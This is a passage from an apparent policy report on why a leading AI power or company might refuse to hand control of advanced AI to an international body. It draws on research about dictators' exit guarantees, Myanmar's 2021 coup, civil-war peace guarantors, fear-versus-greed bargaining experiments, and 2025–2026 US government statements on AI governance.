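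The estimates are also implausibly large. The main one is a reduction of about 90 percentage points in a sample where fewer than a quarter of the rulers were punished, and for longer-serving rulers the reduction exceeds 100 points. Albertus and Menaldo caution that these coefficients can't be read as probabilities. At best, they are evidence for the direction of the effect.

Tanaka similarly found that autocrats who held competitive elections between 1960 and 2004 were more likely to lose power peacefully than those who did not, even after he weighted the two groups to resemble each other on measured characteristics. He also cites a count in which 47 percent of the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 ended up in prison, in exile or dead. Albertus and Menaldo's overall rate is only 17 percent, probably in large part because they studied only transitions to democracy, and dictators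 who lose power to another dictator tend to fare worse. This suggests that a leader in AI has somewhat less to fear from a receiver that democracies control, although none of these rulers gave democracies a technology that could free those democracies from their usual limits.

### Why the paper is not enough

Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a democracy might keep a constitution that its former rulers imposed. Opponents of the constitution may be unable to agree on a replacement. Breaching it would also be a signal for the army and the rest of the old elite to resist together, and a government that ignores one law weakens its authority to enforce others.

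Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, doubt that a constitution written by the old regime is enough to protect it after it gives up power. By their count, 39 of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945 took place under such a constitution. But a newly elected government could declare the document void and offer the old elite just enough to make a coup not worth attempting. The elite would foresee this and stay in power.

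In their model, a military government and an opposition divide a benefit of 1 each period. Suppose the discount factor is again 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Under military rule, a revolution has a 5 percent chance of occurring each period, and it would remove the military for good and halve all later benefits. Military rule is then worth about 6.6 to the military and 1.7 to the opposition. The remaining 1.7 is the expected loss from revolution, so a peaceful transition could benefit both.

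Suppose the military steps down and keeps 90 percent of its ability to hold on to power by force. A coup is worth 5.9 to it, so the new government pays it 5.9 and keeps the rest. The military gets 6.6 by staying, so it refuses to leave. Fearon and Francois prove that the military always refuses in this version of the model, however small its loss of strength. The threat of a coup protects the military from losing everything, but doesn't get it any of the gains from the transition.

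The outcome changes if the military keeps direct control of some sources of income instead of relying on payments from the new government. With the same numbers, it could keep sources that yield 72 percent of the total benefit, worth about 7.2, which is more than it gets by staying in power. The opposition would get the other 28 percent, worth about 2.8, which is more than it has under military rule. It could take more only by starting a fight, and it has no reason to, because its share is already as much as it could expect from fighting.

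If the new government controls the military's payments, it can cut them a little at a time, and the military has to decide whether each cut is worth a coup. If the military instead controls mines or ministries directly, the government can claim them by law, but it then has to send someone to take them from armed men.

With these numbers, the arrangement works only if the military keeps at least 82 percent of its ability to regain power, because otherwise the opposition would demand too large a share. This is again Powell's condition that the shift in power must not exceed what a deal would save. The chance that the military loses its coup threat altogether must also stay below about 6 percent per period, or the military won't collect its income for long enough.

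In the opening example, the international body pays the leader 40 percent of the income from the pooled AI. The leader is then in a similar position to a military that relies on payments from the new government. If the leader instead owned and ran data centres that earned 40 percent of the income, the body would have to seize them to cut the leader's share.

Fearon and Francois also find that when outsiders reward a transition with aid and investment, this helps only if the military directly holds sources of income that grow with the economy. If the new government controls all the income, it can keep the rewards and still pay the military only what a coup would be worth. Similarly, promises that a cooperative AI project would make everyone much richer would probably do little to reassure a former leader if the receiver decides how to divide the wealth.

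### Myanmar's generals and the 2021 coup

Myanmar's military had ruled for decades when it drew up the 2008 constitution. The constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for soldiers, enough to block any amendment, and left three important ministries under military control. It also barred Aung San Suu Kyi, leader of the opposition National League for Democracy (NLD), from becoming president because her children were foreign citizens.

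The NLD won three-quarters of the elected seats in 2015. It couldn't make Suu Kyi president, so it created the post of State Counsellor above the president and gave it to her. The generals considered this unconstitutional and signaled that a coup was possible, but they accepted it. In Fearon and Francois's terms, the NLD had made them a take-it-or-leave-it offer and judged correctly that they would rather accept it than fight. Ko Ni, the lawyer who proposed the post, then worked on a new constitution. A gunman killed him in January 2017, and many people took the murder as a warning.

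The generals could tolerate losing the top office because they still controlled much of the state and the economy. They controlled the Home Affairs ministry, which ran local administration across the country, so they could obstruct policies they disliked. Military-connected businesses controlled the jade trade, which one estimate valued at $31 billion in 2014, about half of official GDP. Relatives and friends of the generals ran the large conglomerates that foreign investors needed as partners. An economic adviser to Suu Kyi guessed that the military controlled about a fifth of the economy through these firms.

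The constitution still gave the military some protection. In January 2020 the NLD proposed 114 amendments to reduce the military's role, and the soldiers in parliament blocked all of them. The NLD never tried to abolish the constitution. The NLD may have respected the rules only because the army backed them, but the rules made it fairly clear to both sides what would provoke a coup.

The arrangement lasted about five years. In November 2020 the NLD won by an even larger margin, including in areas with many soldiers. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the military arrested Suu Kyi and took over the government. A civil war followed. The military held elections in December 2025 and January 2026 but excluded opposition parties. By then it controlled less than half of the country.

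To account for the coup, Fearon and Francois add a warning signal to their model. If the military learns that it is about to permanently lose the ability to threaten a coup, it attacks while it still can. They argue that the 2020 election was such a signal, because it suggested that the generals would never win an election and that their own soldiers were deserting them. This explanation is plausible but hard to verify, because the generals are secretive, their commander also wanted to be head of state, and Fearon and Francois built the model with this case in mind.

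If this account is right, the power that made the generals willing to share control also enabled them to take it back. A former leader in AI that kept enough power to defend its share might also take back control, and would be most tempted just before that power lost its value. For instance, a country that had kept the only factories for advanced chips might cut off supplies shortly before the receiver finished building its own factories. The receiver would expect this and might hide its progress, which would make the former leader more suspicious.

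In the model, advance warning sometimes leaves the old elite, the military, worse off. The prospect of a coup makes the shared arrangement less valuable to the opposition, which then demands a larger share to join it.

### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

When a civil war ends by negotiation, the rebels and the government usually both have to disband their armies so that the country can form a single one. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argued that this explains why so few civil wars end by negotiation. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiations settled 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. After a war between states, both sides keep their armies and can fight again if the other cheats.

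Walter studied 41 civil wars and counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years. Outside powers guaranteed the parties' safety in six wars, and all six settlements succeeded. Only two of the other 35 wars ended in a successful settlement, but many of those 35 never reached formal talks. A fairer comparison covers only the 17 wars that reached them. Among these, settlements succeeded in all six wars with a guarantor and in two of the eleven without one.

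The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both countries the parties relied on forces whose loyalty they could buy, so they had no organised armies of their own to disband.

Her later book *Committing to Peace* extends the data to 1992. By then 62 percent of negotiations had produced a signed agreement, but the parties failed to carry out almost half of these agreements. They could often agree on the issues they had fought over, such as land or elections, but had more trouble getting through the months when each side was giving up its weapons.

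During the negotiations in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, said he would rather the rebels controlled the army and Ian Smith's white government held every seat in parliament than have a parliamentary majority while Smith controlled the army. The rebels signed a peace agreement in 1979, after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and station them where the rebel fighters assembled.

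According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs an interest of its own in the peace, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible way to show that it will act, such as troops on the ground. It doesn't have to be neutral. White Rhodesians regarded Britain as sympathetic to them, which probably made them feel safer.

A guarantor could promise less when the parties kept more power of their own. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie gave little more than his word that the southern rebels would be safe. But the settlement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and split the army command there equally between northerners and southerners. War resumed after eleven years, but Walter counts the peace as a success because it lasted more than five.

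The guarantors' perfect record partly reflects how Walter counted them. She coded a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so success is part of the definition of the strongest guarantees. In 1979, several African states promised to send a peacekeeping force to Chad, but it did not arrive on schedule and the settlement collapsed. Walter treats this as a settlement without a guarantee. That is reasonable for judging whether protection works once it is in place, but a group deciding whether to disarm also has to worry that the protection may never come.

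A later study, *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004), lists wars that resumed despite the presence of United Nations peacekeepers, including wars in Angola, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. Across all civil wars since 1944, fighting resumed almost as often with peacekeepers (39 percent of cases) as without them (42 percent). But the United Nations rarely sends peacekeepers after one side has won outright, when peace is generally more stable. Among wars that ended without a clear winner after the Cold War, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them.

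Fortna adjusted for the difficulty of the cases and concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to stable peace. In an interview (Legatis 2011, *Q&A*), she discussed her finding that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna 2020) reviewed many later studies and also found a strong relationship, despite well-known problems with some missions. So outside protection probably helps a good deal, but less reliably than Walter's six out of six suggests.

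Some wars end without a guarantor or even a treaty. Wagner (2026), in *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, reports that almost half of the civil wars that ended informally have not resumed. Often the front lines had stabilised and both sides kept their weapons, so neither had to trust the other. These cases fit Walter's theory, in which the parties need a guarantor because they disarm. Guarantors are also becoming harder to find. The United Nations has 40 percent fewer peacekeeping personnel than a decade ago and announced another large cut at the end of 2025.

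Keeping weapons also has risks. According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, Monica Duffy Toft studied 137 civil wars and found that those ending in a negotiated settlement were twice as likely to resume as those ending in victory. Both sides may still be able to fight after a settlement, which was also the problem in Myanmar.

### The ones who never gave up power

Selection can bias all these studies in either direction, because nobody assigns constitutions or peacekeepers at random. If the dictators who write constitutions were already safe, the constitutions will look more effective than they are. Peacekeepers will look less effective than they are if they go to the most dangerous places.

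Walter tested whether outside powers back settlements that would have succeeded anyway. The link between guarantees and success remained strong among the 17 wars with formal negotiations. She also looked for settlements that had resolved everything except security. In Uganda in 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share political power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement. This supports her theory, although the two countries may have declined because they expected the agreement to fail. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, noted that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about, so it is hard to tell how often guarantors choose settlements that were already likely to succeed.

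Rulers who kept their power because they expected mistreatment are harder still to learn about. Suppose half of all dictators would face a 10 percent risk of punishment if they stepped down, and the other half a 60 percent risk. If only the safer half step down, researchers who study departures will find that 10 percent end in punishment, although the average risk across all dictators was 35 percent. The dictators who stayed may therefore have judged their own danger correctly, even though few of those who left were punished.

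The first handovers of AI control might mislead in the same way. A company on good terms with its government, or a country with many allies in the receiving body, would have the least to fear and might well go first. If it fared well, an actor with more enemies would learn little from that about its own prospects.

Some dictators may stay in power for reasons unrelated to danger. Albertus and Menaldo point out that another year in office is valuable in itself, so a ruler who would be just as safe leaving later may put it off. Researchers cannot separate this greed motive from fear using records of who left and what happened to them.

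### From persons and armed groups to states and companies

A dictator who fears for his life and liberty can sometimes protect both by moving abroad. White Rhodesians could keep British citizenship, which gave them a way to leave. Executives of an AI company might do something similar, but a country cannot move. A head of government or chief executive who had secured immunity and a comfortable position might also sign a handover that left the country or the shareholders unprotected.

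Walter's comparison suggests that a country that keeps its own army and nuclear weapons could hand over control of advanced AI more safely than rebels can disarm, unless AI comes to determine who wins wars.

In that case the country would need a guarantor, and Walter's requirement that the guarantor have enough force to punish cheating is hard to meet. Britain was much stronger than either side in Rhodesia, but no outside country is much stronger than the United States or China today, and probably none could coerce an international body with a monopoly on advanced AI. Guarantors in civil wars could also leave once the country had a new government and a shared army. In an AI handover the receiver might keep getting stronger for decades, so the guarantor may never be able to leave safely.

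Income that the former leader holds directly may also protect it less in AI than in Myanmar. A jade mine keeps producing as long as soldiers guard it, but a data centre loses much of its value if the receiver stops supplying new models or chips, which the receiver can do without attacking anyone. The former leader would then have to decide whether to start a fight, a position Fearon and Francois think it should avoid. Control of something the receiver needs and cannot quickly replace, such as chip factories, would be more useful than a share of the data centres.

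Companies are in the weakest position. Myanmar's generals could keep their businesses because the elected government would have had to take them from an army. A company that hands its models to its own government but keeps some of its data centres has no army to protect them, though the government might not seize them for fear of frightening investors in other companies. A foreign state could object but would rarely risk a conflict over another country's company.

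## Experiments that separate fear from greed

In the earlier example, the deal is worth 70 if the receiver honors it and 10 if it does not. A leader who fears betrayal and could get 60 by staying ahead refuses, and so does a leader who trusts the receiver but could get 90 by staying ahead. Historical records rarely contain the numbers needed to tell these two cases apart.

In a laboratory, an experimenter can measure fear and greed separately by changing the payoffs. Raising the leader's payoff from being betrayed from 10 to 60 means the leader loses nothing by betrayal, so the number of refusals that this eliminates measures fear. To measure greed, the experimenter can keep the betrayal payoff at 10 and cut the payoff from refusing from 90 to 70, so that refusing earns no more than a deal that the receiver keeps.

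Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A player loses 3 by cooperating with a defector (1 instead of 4), which experimenters call fear or risk. A player gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator (10 instead of 7), which they call greed or temptation. Experimenters can change either the loss or the gain without changing the other.

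### Bargaining when power is about to shift

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) reports an experiment that put students in much the same position as the declining side in the bargaining models. In each period, one player (the offerer) proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other (the responder) accepted or refused. If the responder refused, both players paid 20 cents and a computer held a lottery, whose winner collected the whole dollar in every period that remained. The responder's chance of winning the lottery was 70 percent in the first period and 30 percent in every later one. The responder therefore resembles a leader considering a handover, and the offerer resembles the receiver.

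After each period, the computer determined at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 30 percent in one treatment and 70 percent in the other, so the short game averaged about 1.4 periods and the long one about 3.3.

In the long game, a responder who refused at once could expect $2.13, while one who accepted could expect at most $1.56, even if the offerer gave up the entire first dollar. That is because the offerer would later have no reason to concede more than about 24 cents per period. A purely self-interested responder should therefore refuse every first offer. Yet a fixed 70 cents in every period would have left both players better off than the lottery, if the offerer could have been held to it. In the short game the future mattered less, and a first offer of 73 cents should have been enough for the responder to accept.

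Tingley recruited 72 students, 36 for each treatment, in sessions of 12. Each student played anonymously against all 11 others in the session, then repeated the sequence. Sessions lasted about an hour, and students earned an average of $17 in the short game and $24 in the long one.

| First offers that responders refused | Short game | Long game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55 percent | 54 percent |
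| All offers, second time through | 51 percent | 63 percent |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first time through | 24 percent | 43 percent |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second time through | 35 percent | 61 percent |

Once the students had some experience, they refused more often in the long game, as the theory predicts. Across all offers, the difference was only 12 percentage points, and chance could fairly easily have produced it (*p* = 0.08 in a one-sided test). Responders refused nearly all offers below 50 cents in both games, so the comparison among generous offers is more informative. The difference among those offers was 26 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

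But fear of the coming shift in power can't explain most of the refusals. Responders in the short game turned down about half of all first offers. Many of these offers were too low, since the average was 63 cents the second time through. But responders also refused 35 percent of the offers of 70 cents or more, even though refusing gained them at most 3 cents. They may have misjudged the odds, enjoyed the gamble or resented the offerer. Responders in the long game accepted 39 percent of the generous offers, even though accepting 70 cents cost them about 87 cents on average if the offerer later used its full strength.

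Tingley's experiment compares a long future with a short one. It doesn't test whether a binding promise would change behavior, because power shifted in both treatments. The lottery also cost the two players 40 cents together, which was 28 percent of everything they could expect to share in the short game but only 12 percent in the long one. Responders may have refused more in the long game partly because the lottery cost them relatively less. Powell's condition includes both the shift in power and the cost of fighting, since it compares the size of the shift with what a deal would save, but the 26-point difference therefore doesn't measure fear alone.

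Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* tests the commitment problem more directly. Quek compared it in the laboratory with private information, the other standard explanation of war between rational states, in which each side hides its strength or its willingness to fight. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information added little. If the same is true of a handover, the parties could inspect each other's data centres and publish their intentions and still fail to agree, because the leader is worried about what the receiver will want later.

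### A refund or an equal share

The best-known attempt to remove fear and greed one at a time comes from research on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) let each member of a seven-person group keep $5 or contribute it. If enough members contributed (three in some groups, five in others), everyone received $10, including those who had kept their $5.

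A member might keep the $5 out of fear that too few others would contribute and the money would be lost, or out of greed, hoping to end up with $15 when the others reached the target. Dawes and colleagues removed the fear in some groups with a money-back guarantee, which returned the $5 to contributors if the group missed its target. In other groups they removed the greed with a fair-share rule. If the group reached its target, the rule took $5 from everyone who had not contributed, so all members ended up with $10.

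| Condition | Contributor gets (target reached / missed) | Non-contributor gets (target reached / missed) | Contributed, target of three | Contributed, target of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | $10 / $0 | $15 / $5 | 51 percent | 64 percent |
| Money-back guarantee | $10 / $5 | $15 / $5 | 61 percent | 65 percent |
| Fair share | $10 / $0 | $10 / $5 | 86 percent | 93 percent |

Removing greed raised contributions far more than removing fear did. The fair-share rule raised them by 35 percentage points with a target of three and by 29 with a target of five. The guarantee raised them by only 10 points and 1 point, respectively, and over three replications Dawes and colleagues found it no more successful than the standard game.

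With a target of three, members had much less reason for fear than for greed, so the guarantee had little fear to remove. If the six other members each contributed independently with a probability of 51 percent, a contributor had only a 10 percent chance of losing the $5, while a member who held back had a 67 percent chance of getting $15. The game with a target of five is a fairer test because, at a contribution rate of 64 percent, the chance of losing the money was 37 percent and the chance of a free ride was 30 percent, with $5 at stake either way. The guarantee still made almost no difference.

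Dawes and colleagues had expected the refund guarantee to undermine itself. A member who thinks the refund will persuade the others to contribute also expects the group to reach its target without another $5, and so does best by keeping the money. Under the fair-share rule, a member who expects the others to contribute gains nothing by holding back. Participants' stated expectations of one another gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that it could not account for the whole difference.

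The fair-share rule also reduced fear, even though contributors could still lose their $5. Everyone knew that nobody else had a reason to hold back, so a loss became much less likely. The 29 points therefore don't measure only each member's own greed. Some people who contributed only under this rule may have wanted to contribute all along but worried about the others' greed.

This matters for AI because a leader may fear the receiver's members for that reason. A guarantee that returned the leader's models if the deal collapsed would leave the other members as tempted as before to take the leader's share. A rule that made taking it unprofitable would reduce both fear and greed. In the laboratory, though, the experimenter enforced such a rule by taking the $5, and no participant could stop this. With AI, someone would have to be able to enforce the rule against a government that controlled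 the world's most powerful AI.

The fear in this game is also milder than a leader's. A contributor might waste $5 because too few people joined, but nobody gained power from the money and then turned on the contributors. The guarantee's failure is therefore much stronger evidence about leaders who worry that a handover would achieve nothing because other countries stayed out than about leaders who worry that the receiver would punish them.

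### Where later tests disagree

Later experiments have produced different results on which motive is stronger. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) agrees with Dawes and colleagues. In its experiments, which varied the two motives separately in games that participants played once, temptation had the largest effect on cooperation and risk had no significant effect. Temptation worked partly through beliefs, because players expected less cooperation when the other player stood to gain a lot by defecting.

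*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same research, reports three experiments with 1,993 participants. Its most robust finding was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection, an effect distinct from both fear and greed. For a handover, this would mean that making the deal more valuable relative to continuing the race makes cooperation more likely. The bargaining models give a different reason to expect this, which is that avoiding a more wasteful race leaves more to share.

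In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) came closer to the opposite conclusion. She compared 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, which had more than 3,500 participants in total. Differences in risk best explained why cooperation rates varied between studies when people played only once, while differences in temptation best explained the variation when they played a fixed number of rounds. Mengel advises policymakers who want more cooperation to reduce the risk of cooperating before trying to reduce temptation.

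A handover to a body with a monopoly on advanced AI is more like a game played once than a repeated one, because the leader can't withdraw its cooperation in the next round. Mengel's results suggest that fear should matter most in such a game. Mengel's comparison covers a wider range of games than an experiment that changes only one payoff, but the experiment gives better evidence of cause because the 96 studies Mengel compared differed in more than their payoffs.

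*Cooperation in PD Games* also used one-shot games and found that both fear and greed helped to predict choices. Players cooperated more if they had already coordinated successfully in an easier game, especially if they had played it repeatedly with the same partner. A leader and a receiver that had already run a smaller joint project might benefit in the same way, but success in a game with little temptation is weak evidence of how a partner will act once it has overwhelming power.

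A refund worked better in a field experiment than it did for Dawes and colleagues. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university that was raising money towards a set goal. Households gave more when the university promised to return their gifts if it missed the goal. They gave nearly six times as much when it announced that it already had 67 percent of the money as when it announced 10 percent. Donors have less reason to fear wasting a gift when most of the goal is already met, so reduced fear may also explain some of that increase, but the announcement could equally have persuaded people that the campaign was a good one.

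The size of the possible loss probably explains part of the disagreement. In most of these games, a cooperator can lose about as much as a defector can gain. When experimenters made the possible loss from cooperating larger than the possible gain, the usual pattern reversed and fear deterred more people than greed. The leader with 60 in hand is in this position, since it would gain 10 if the receiver keeps the deal and lose 50 if the receiver breaks it. The money-back guarantee experiment shows that greed can dominate when the amounts behind the two motives are similar, but in a handover the amount behind fear might be much larger. The experiment therefore doesn't show that leaders in AI are mostly greedy.

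### What people pay to keep the decision

Neither the refund nor the fair-share rule affects someone who wants control for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to measure this motive in money.

The participants played in pairs, a principal and an agent, who disagreed about which of two versions of a project was better. The principal started with the right to decide and could give it to the agent. Whoever held the right chose the version and an effort level, which set the percentage chance that the project would succeed. Only that player paid for the effort.

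A principal might have kept the right to decide only because she doubted that the agent would make enough effort. To rule this out, Bartling and colleagues had each principal name the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. The right passed to the agent if the agent had chosen at least that much effort, and otherwise she kept it. She did not have to guess what the agent would do, and her best answer was the effort level at which keeping the right and giving it up were equally attractive.

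At that level, delegating and keeping control each amount to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. In the second part of the experiment, the principals put a value on both lotteries without any reference to the earlier game. On average, they valued the delegation lottery 16.7 percent more than the control lottery. The two values should have been equal if control had meant nothing to them, so the difference is the extra they had demanded before they would let someone else decide.

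Most participants showed such a premium, and it appeared in all ten versions of the game. People who demanded a high premium in one version tended to do so in others, which suggests a fairly stable preference. The premium also grew with the amount at stake, which matters because a fixed premium of a few cents would be irrelevant to decisions about billions.

With a premium of 16.7 percent, the leader who could get 60 by staying ahead would want a deal worth 70 before giving up the decision, which is exactly what the promised deal is worth in the example. The leader would be indifferent to the offer if the receiver were certain to keep it, and would refuse if there were even a 1 percent chance of betrayal. An observer could easily attribute that refusal to fear, although the leader's fear is tiny.

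The premium was larger when the interests of principal and agent were more closely aligned. Filling the receiver with the leader's friends would reduce the risk of mistreatment, but it might not reassure a leader who still wants to be the one who decides. Bartling and colleagues also cite experiments in which people kept control over others whose interests perfectly matched their own.

Bartling and colleagues also give an example from business. In 1998, Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham planned what would have been the largest merger in history at the time, but it failed because their top executives could not agree on who would decide what in the new company. The two firms merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that this is an anecdote, and the executives may also have been thinking of their salaries. But it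 shows how an agreement that suited two large organisations could depend on what a few people wanted for themselves.

Governments and boards usually decide as groups, and experimenters have also given the decision right to teams. Teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right much less than individuals did, and often placed no measurable value on it, while teams that argued over their decisions valued it very highly. A divided cabinet might therefore hold on to control of AI more tightly than a united one, though a small laboratory team is a poor model of a cabinet.

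### From an hour's game to a handover

Laboratory experiments give better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. If students refuse more generous offers when they face a longer future of weakness, then the mechanism in the bargaining models can influence real people. But we can't infer from this how many governments would refuse. The 61 percent in Tingley's long game depends on a 20-cent penalty, a lottery and a dollar to divide, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI.

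Tingley sees no clear reason why officials would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. People with experience of shifting power might behave more as the theory predicts, and do so sooner. He also notes that the students were mostly liberal and that conservatives tend to be more willing to support preventive war, so a broader sample might refuse more often in both treatments.

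Experience may matter more than occupation. The first time they played, students refused about equally often in the short and the long game, and the overall difference appeared only after each had played 11 opponents. A government will hand over control of advanced AI once, without practice, but it can employ people who have studied the problem. Tingley ran the long game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse a first offer, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so the lecture may have had no effect.

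Short games can also make people look more cooperative than they would be later. In several public-goods experiments without a target, participants began by contributing at least half their money but were contributing less than a fifth after repeated rounds. Dawes and colleagues had participants choose only once, so the contribution rates of 51 and 64 percent in the standard game might have fallen with practice.

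Most of these games also leave out conversation, which is a large part of diplomacy. In an experiment that Dawes ran with two other colleagues in 1977, 31 percent of participants cooperated when they could not discuss the choice and 71 percent when they could, although nothing they said was binding. Tingley asked whether such talk would help when power is about to shift, but did not test it. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the players in the 1977 experiment were equals and would remain so, whereas a receiver has a growing incentive to go back on what it said.

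Small stakes are the hardest limitation to get around. A student who trusted the wrong person in one of these games lost a few dollars. An experimenter can multiply the payments by ten, but cannot ethically expose anyone to a ruinous loss, let alone one that would last for generations. People may treat that kind of loss differently from losing a large sum of money, and a head of government would also be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else in the country.

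Within those limits, Tingley's game could be adapted to a handover. In one treatment, the computer would hold the offerer to the first division in every later period. Responders who refused 70 cents in the original game but accepted it under this rule would have refused out of fear. In a second treatment, the computer would enforce the same division and the responder would also keep a veto over some later choice. Responders who accepted only with the veto would have refused earlier to keep control. To test for greed, the experimenter could raise the responder's chance of winning the lottery until even an enforced 70 cents was worth less than refusing. Officials could play the game as easily as students, and their choices would be better evidence of their motives than what they tell journalists.

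## What governments and AI companies have said and done

No official or executive in charge of advanced AI has taken part in an experiment like that, so the evidence about their motives comes from speeches, orders, contracts and lawsuits from 2025 and 2026, much of it produced for an audience. Each possible reason for refusing a handover should leave different evidence in that record.

| Main reason for refusing | What the leader would ask for | What would change its mind |
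|---|---|---|
| Fear of mistreatment by the receiver | Vetoes, courts, slow stages, retained power | A guarantee it believes |
| Greed, in the sense used here | Rules that slow its rivals more than itself | Only a share worth more than staying ahead |
| Control for its own sake | The final say | A right that leaves part of the decision with it |
| Doubt about the danger | Nothing, since it sees no problem to solve | Evidence that the race is dangerous |
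| Distrust of the receiver's competence | A different receiver, or none | A receiver that has run something similar well |

A leader that doubts the danger or thinks the receiver is incompetent would refuse even a guaranteed deal. In the earlier example, staying ahead was worth 60, given the dangers of the race, and the deal was worth 70. A leader that thinks the race is safe might value staying ahead at 75, and one that expects a slow bureaucracy to waste the pooled AI might value the deal at 55. Both would count as greedy by this report's definition, but evidence could change their minds without anyone offering them a larger share.

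### Washington's reasons

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The U.S. government also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year that such efforts were counterproductive and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

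Kratsios gave fuller reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February. He argued that international efforts were either symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination, that bureaucracies would hold the technology back, and that centralising AI in the name of safety increased the danger of "tyrannical control". The last reason is the closest he came to the fear motive, but he was warning about tyranny in general and did not describe an international body turning on the United States. He also named no safeguard that would make such a body acceptable, whereas the American officials of 1946 had asked for several.

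Much of the speech was a sales pitch. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using America's leading AI platforms lived abroad. He also announced loans and other help for countries that buy American systems. A body that controlled American models would have a say over all those sales, so profit is an obvious reason to refuse to hand over control. But Kratsios was speaking to foreign customers, and would probably have talked about sales whatever his government's main reason for refusing was.

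President Trump has been more direct about wanting to stay ahead. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He also said people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". The first remark suggests greed, and the second suggests doubt about the danger. These reinforce each other because the lead is more valuable if the race is safer.

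In early November Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position", and he claimed that China had no comparable rules (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Taken literally, this is a fear of falling behind a rival, and it would disappear if China accepted the same limits and inspectors could confirm it. A promise by the body receiving control to treat the United States well would not address that fear.

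Ten days later Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "robust regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used White House pool reports, also has "robust", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation". If he said "globalist", he left room for strict American rules, which would fit the control motive or a fear of foreign receivers. If he said "robust", he objected to strict rules whoever writes them, which better fits greed or doubt about the danger.

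Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says that in May 2026 Trump delayed an executive order that would have created a voluntary system for reporting advanced AI releases, because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The reports would have gone to the US government, and no majority of foreign states would have gained power over the United States, so fear of handing control to an international body cannot explain the delay.

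In November the Commerce Department issued a rule extending American licence requirements for advanced chips to data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Business Standard, the aim is to stop China from using American chips in other countries. The US government is therefore willing to regulate other countries' access to AI but refuses to let them regulate its own. This is consistent with wanting to keep its lead or its freedom of decision, but also with simply being afraid of China.

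### Politics at home

Some of the American position may have little to do with any body that would receive control of AI. On 24 September, hours before a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The same day, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI. Trump rejected guardrails in public while his officials discussed them, so he was presumably speaking partly to voters and companies.

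The companies also influence policy. Business Standard reports that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had an outsized influence on the White House's approach to China and AI, and that the scandal around his departure emboldened members of Congress who want stricter export controls. A change in the president's advisers could therefore shift the American position even if other countries' offers stayed the same. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists AI companies' influence among the things that could make restraining AI politically infeasible for governments, though he considers it reversible.

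### Who asks for control, and who asks for rules

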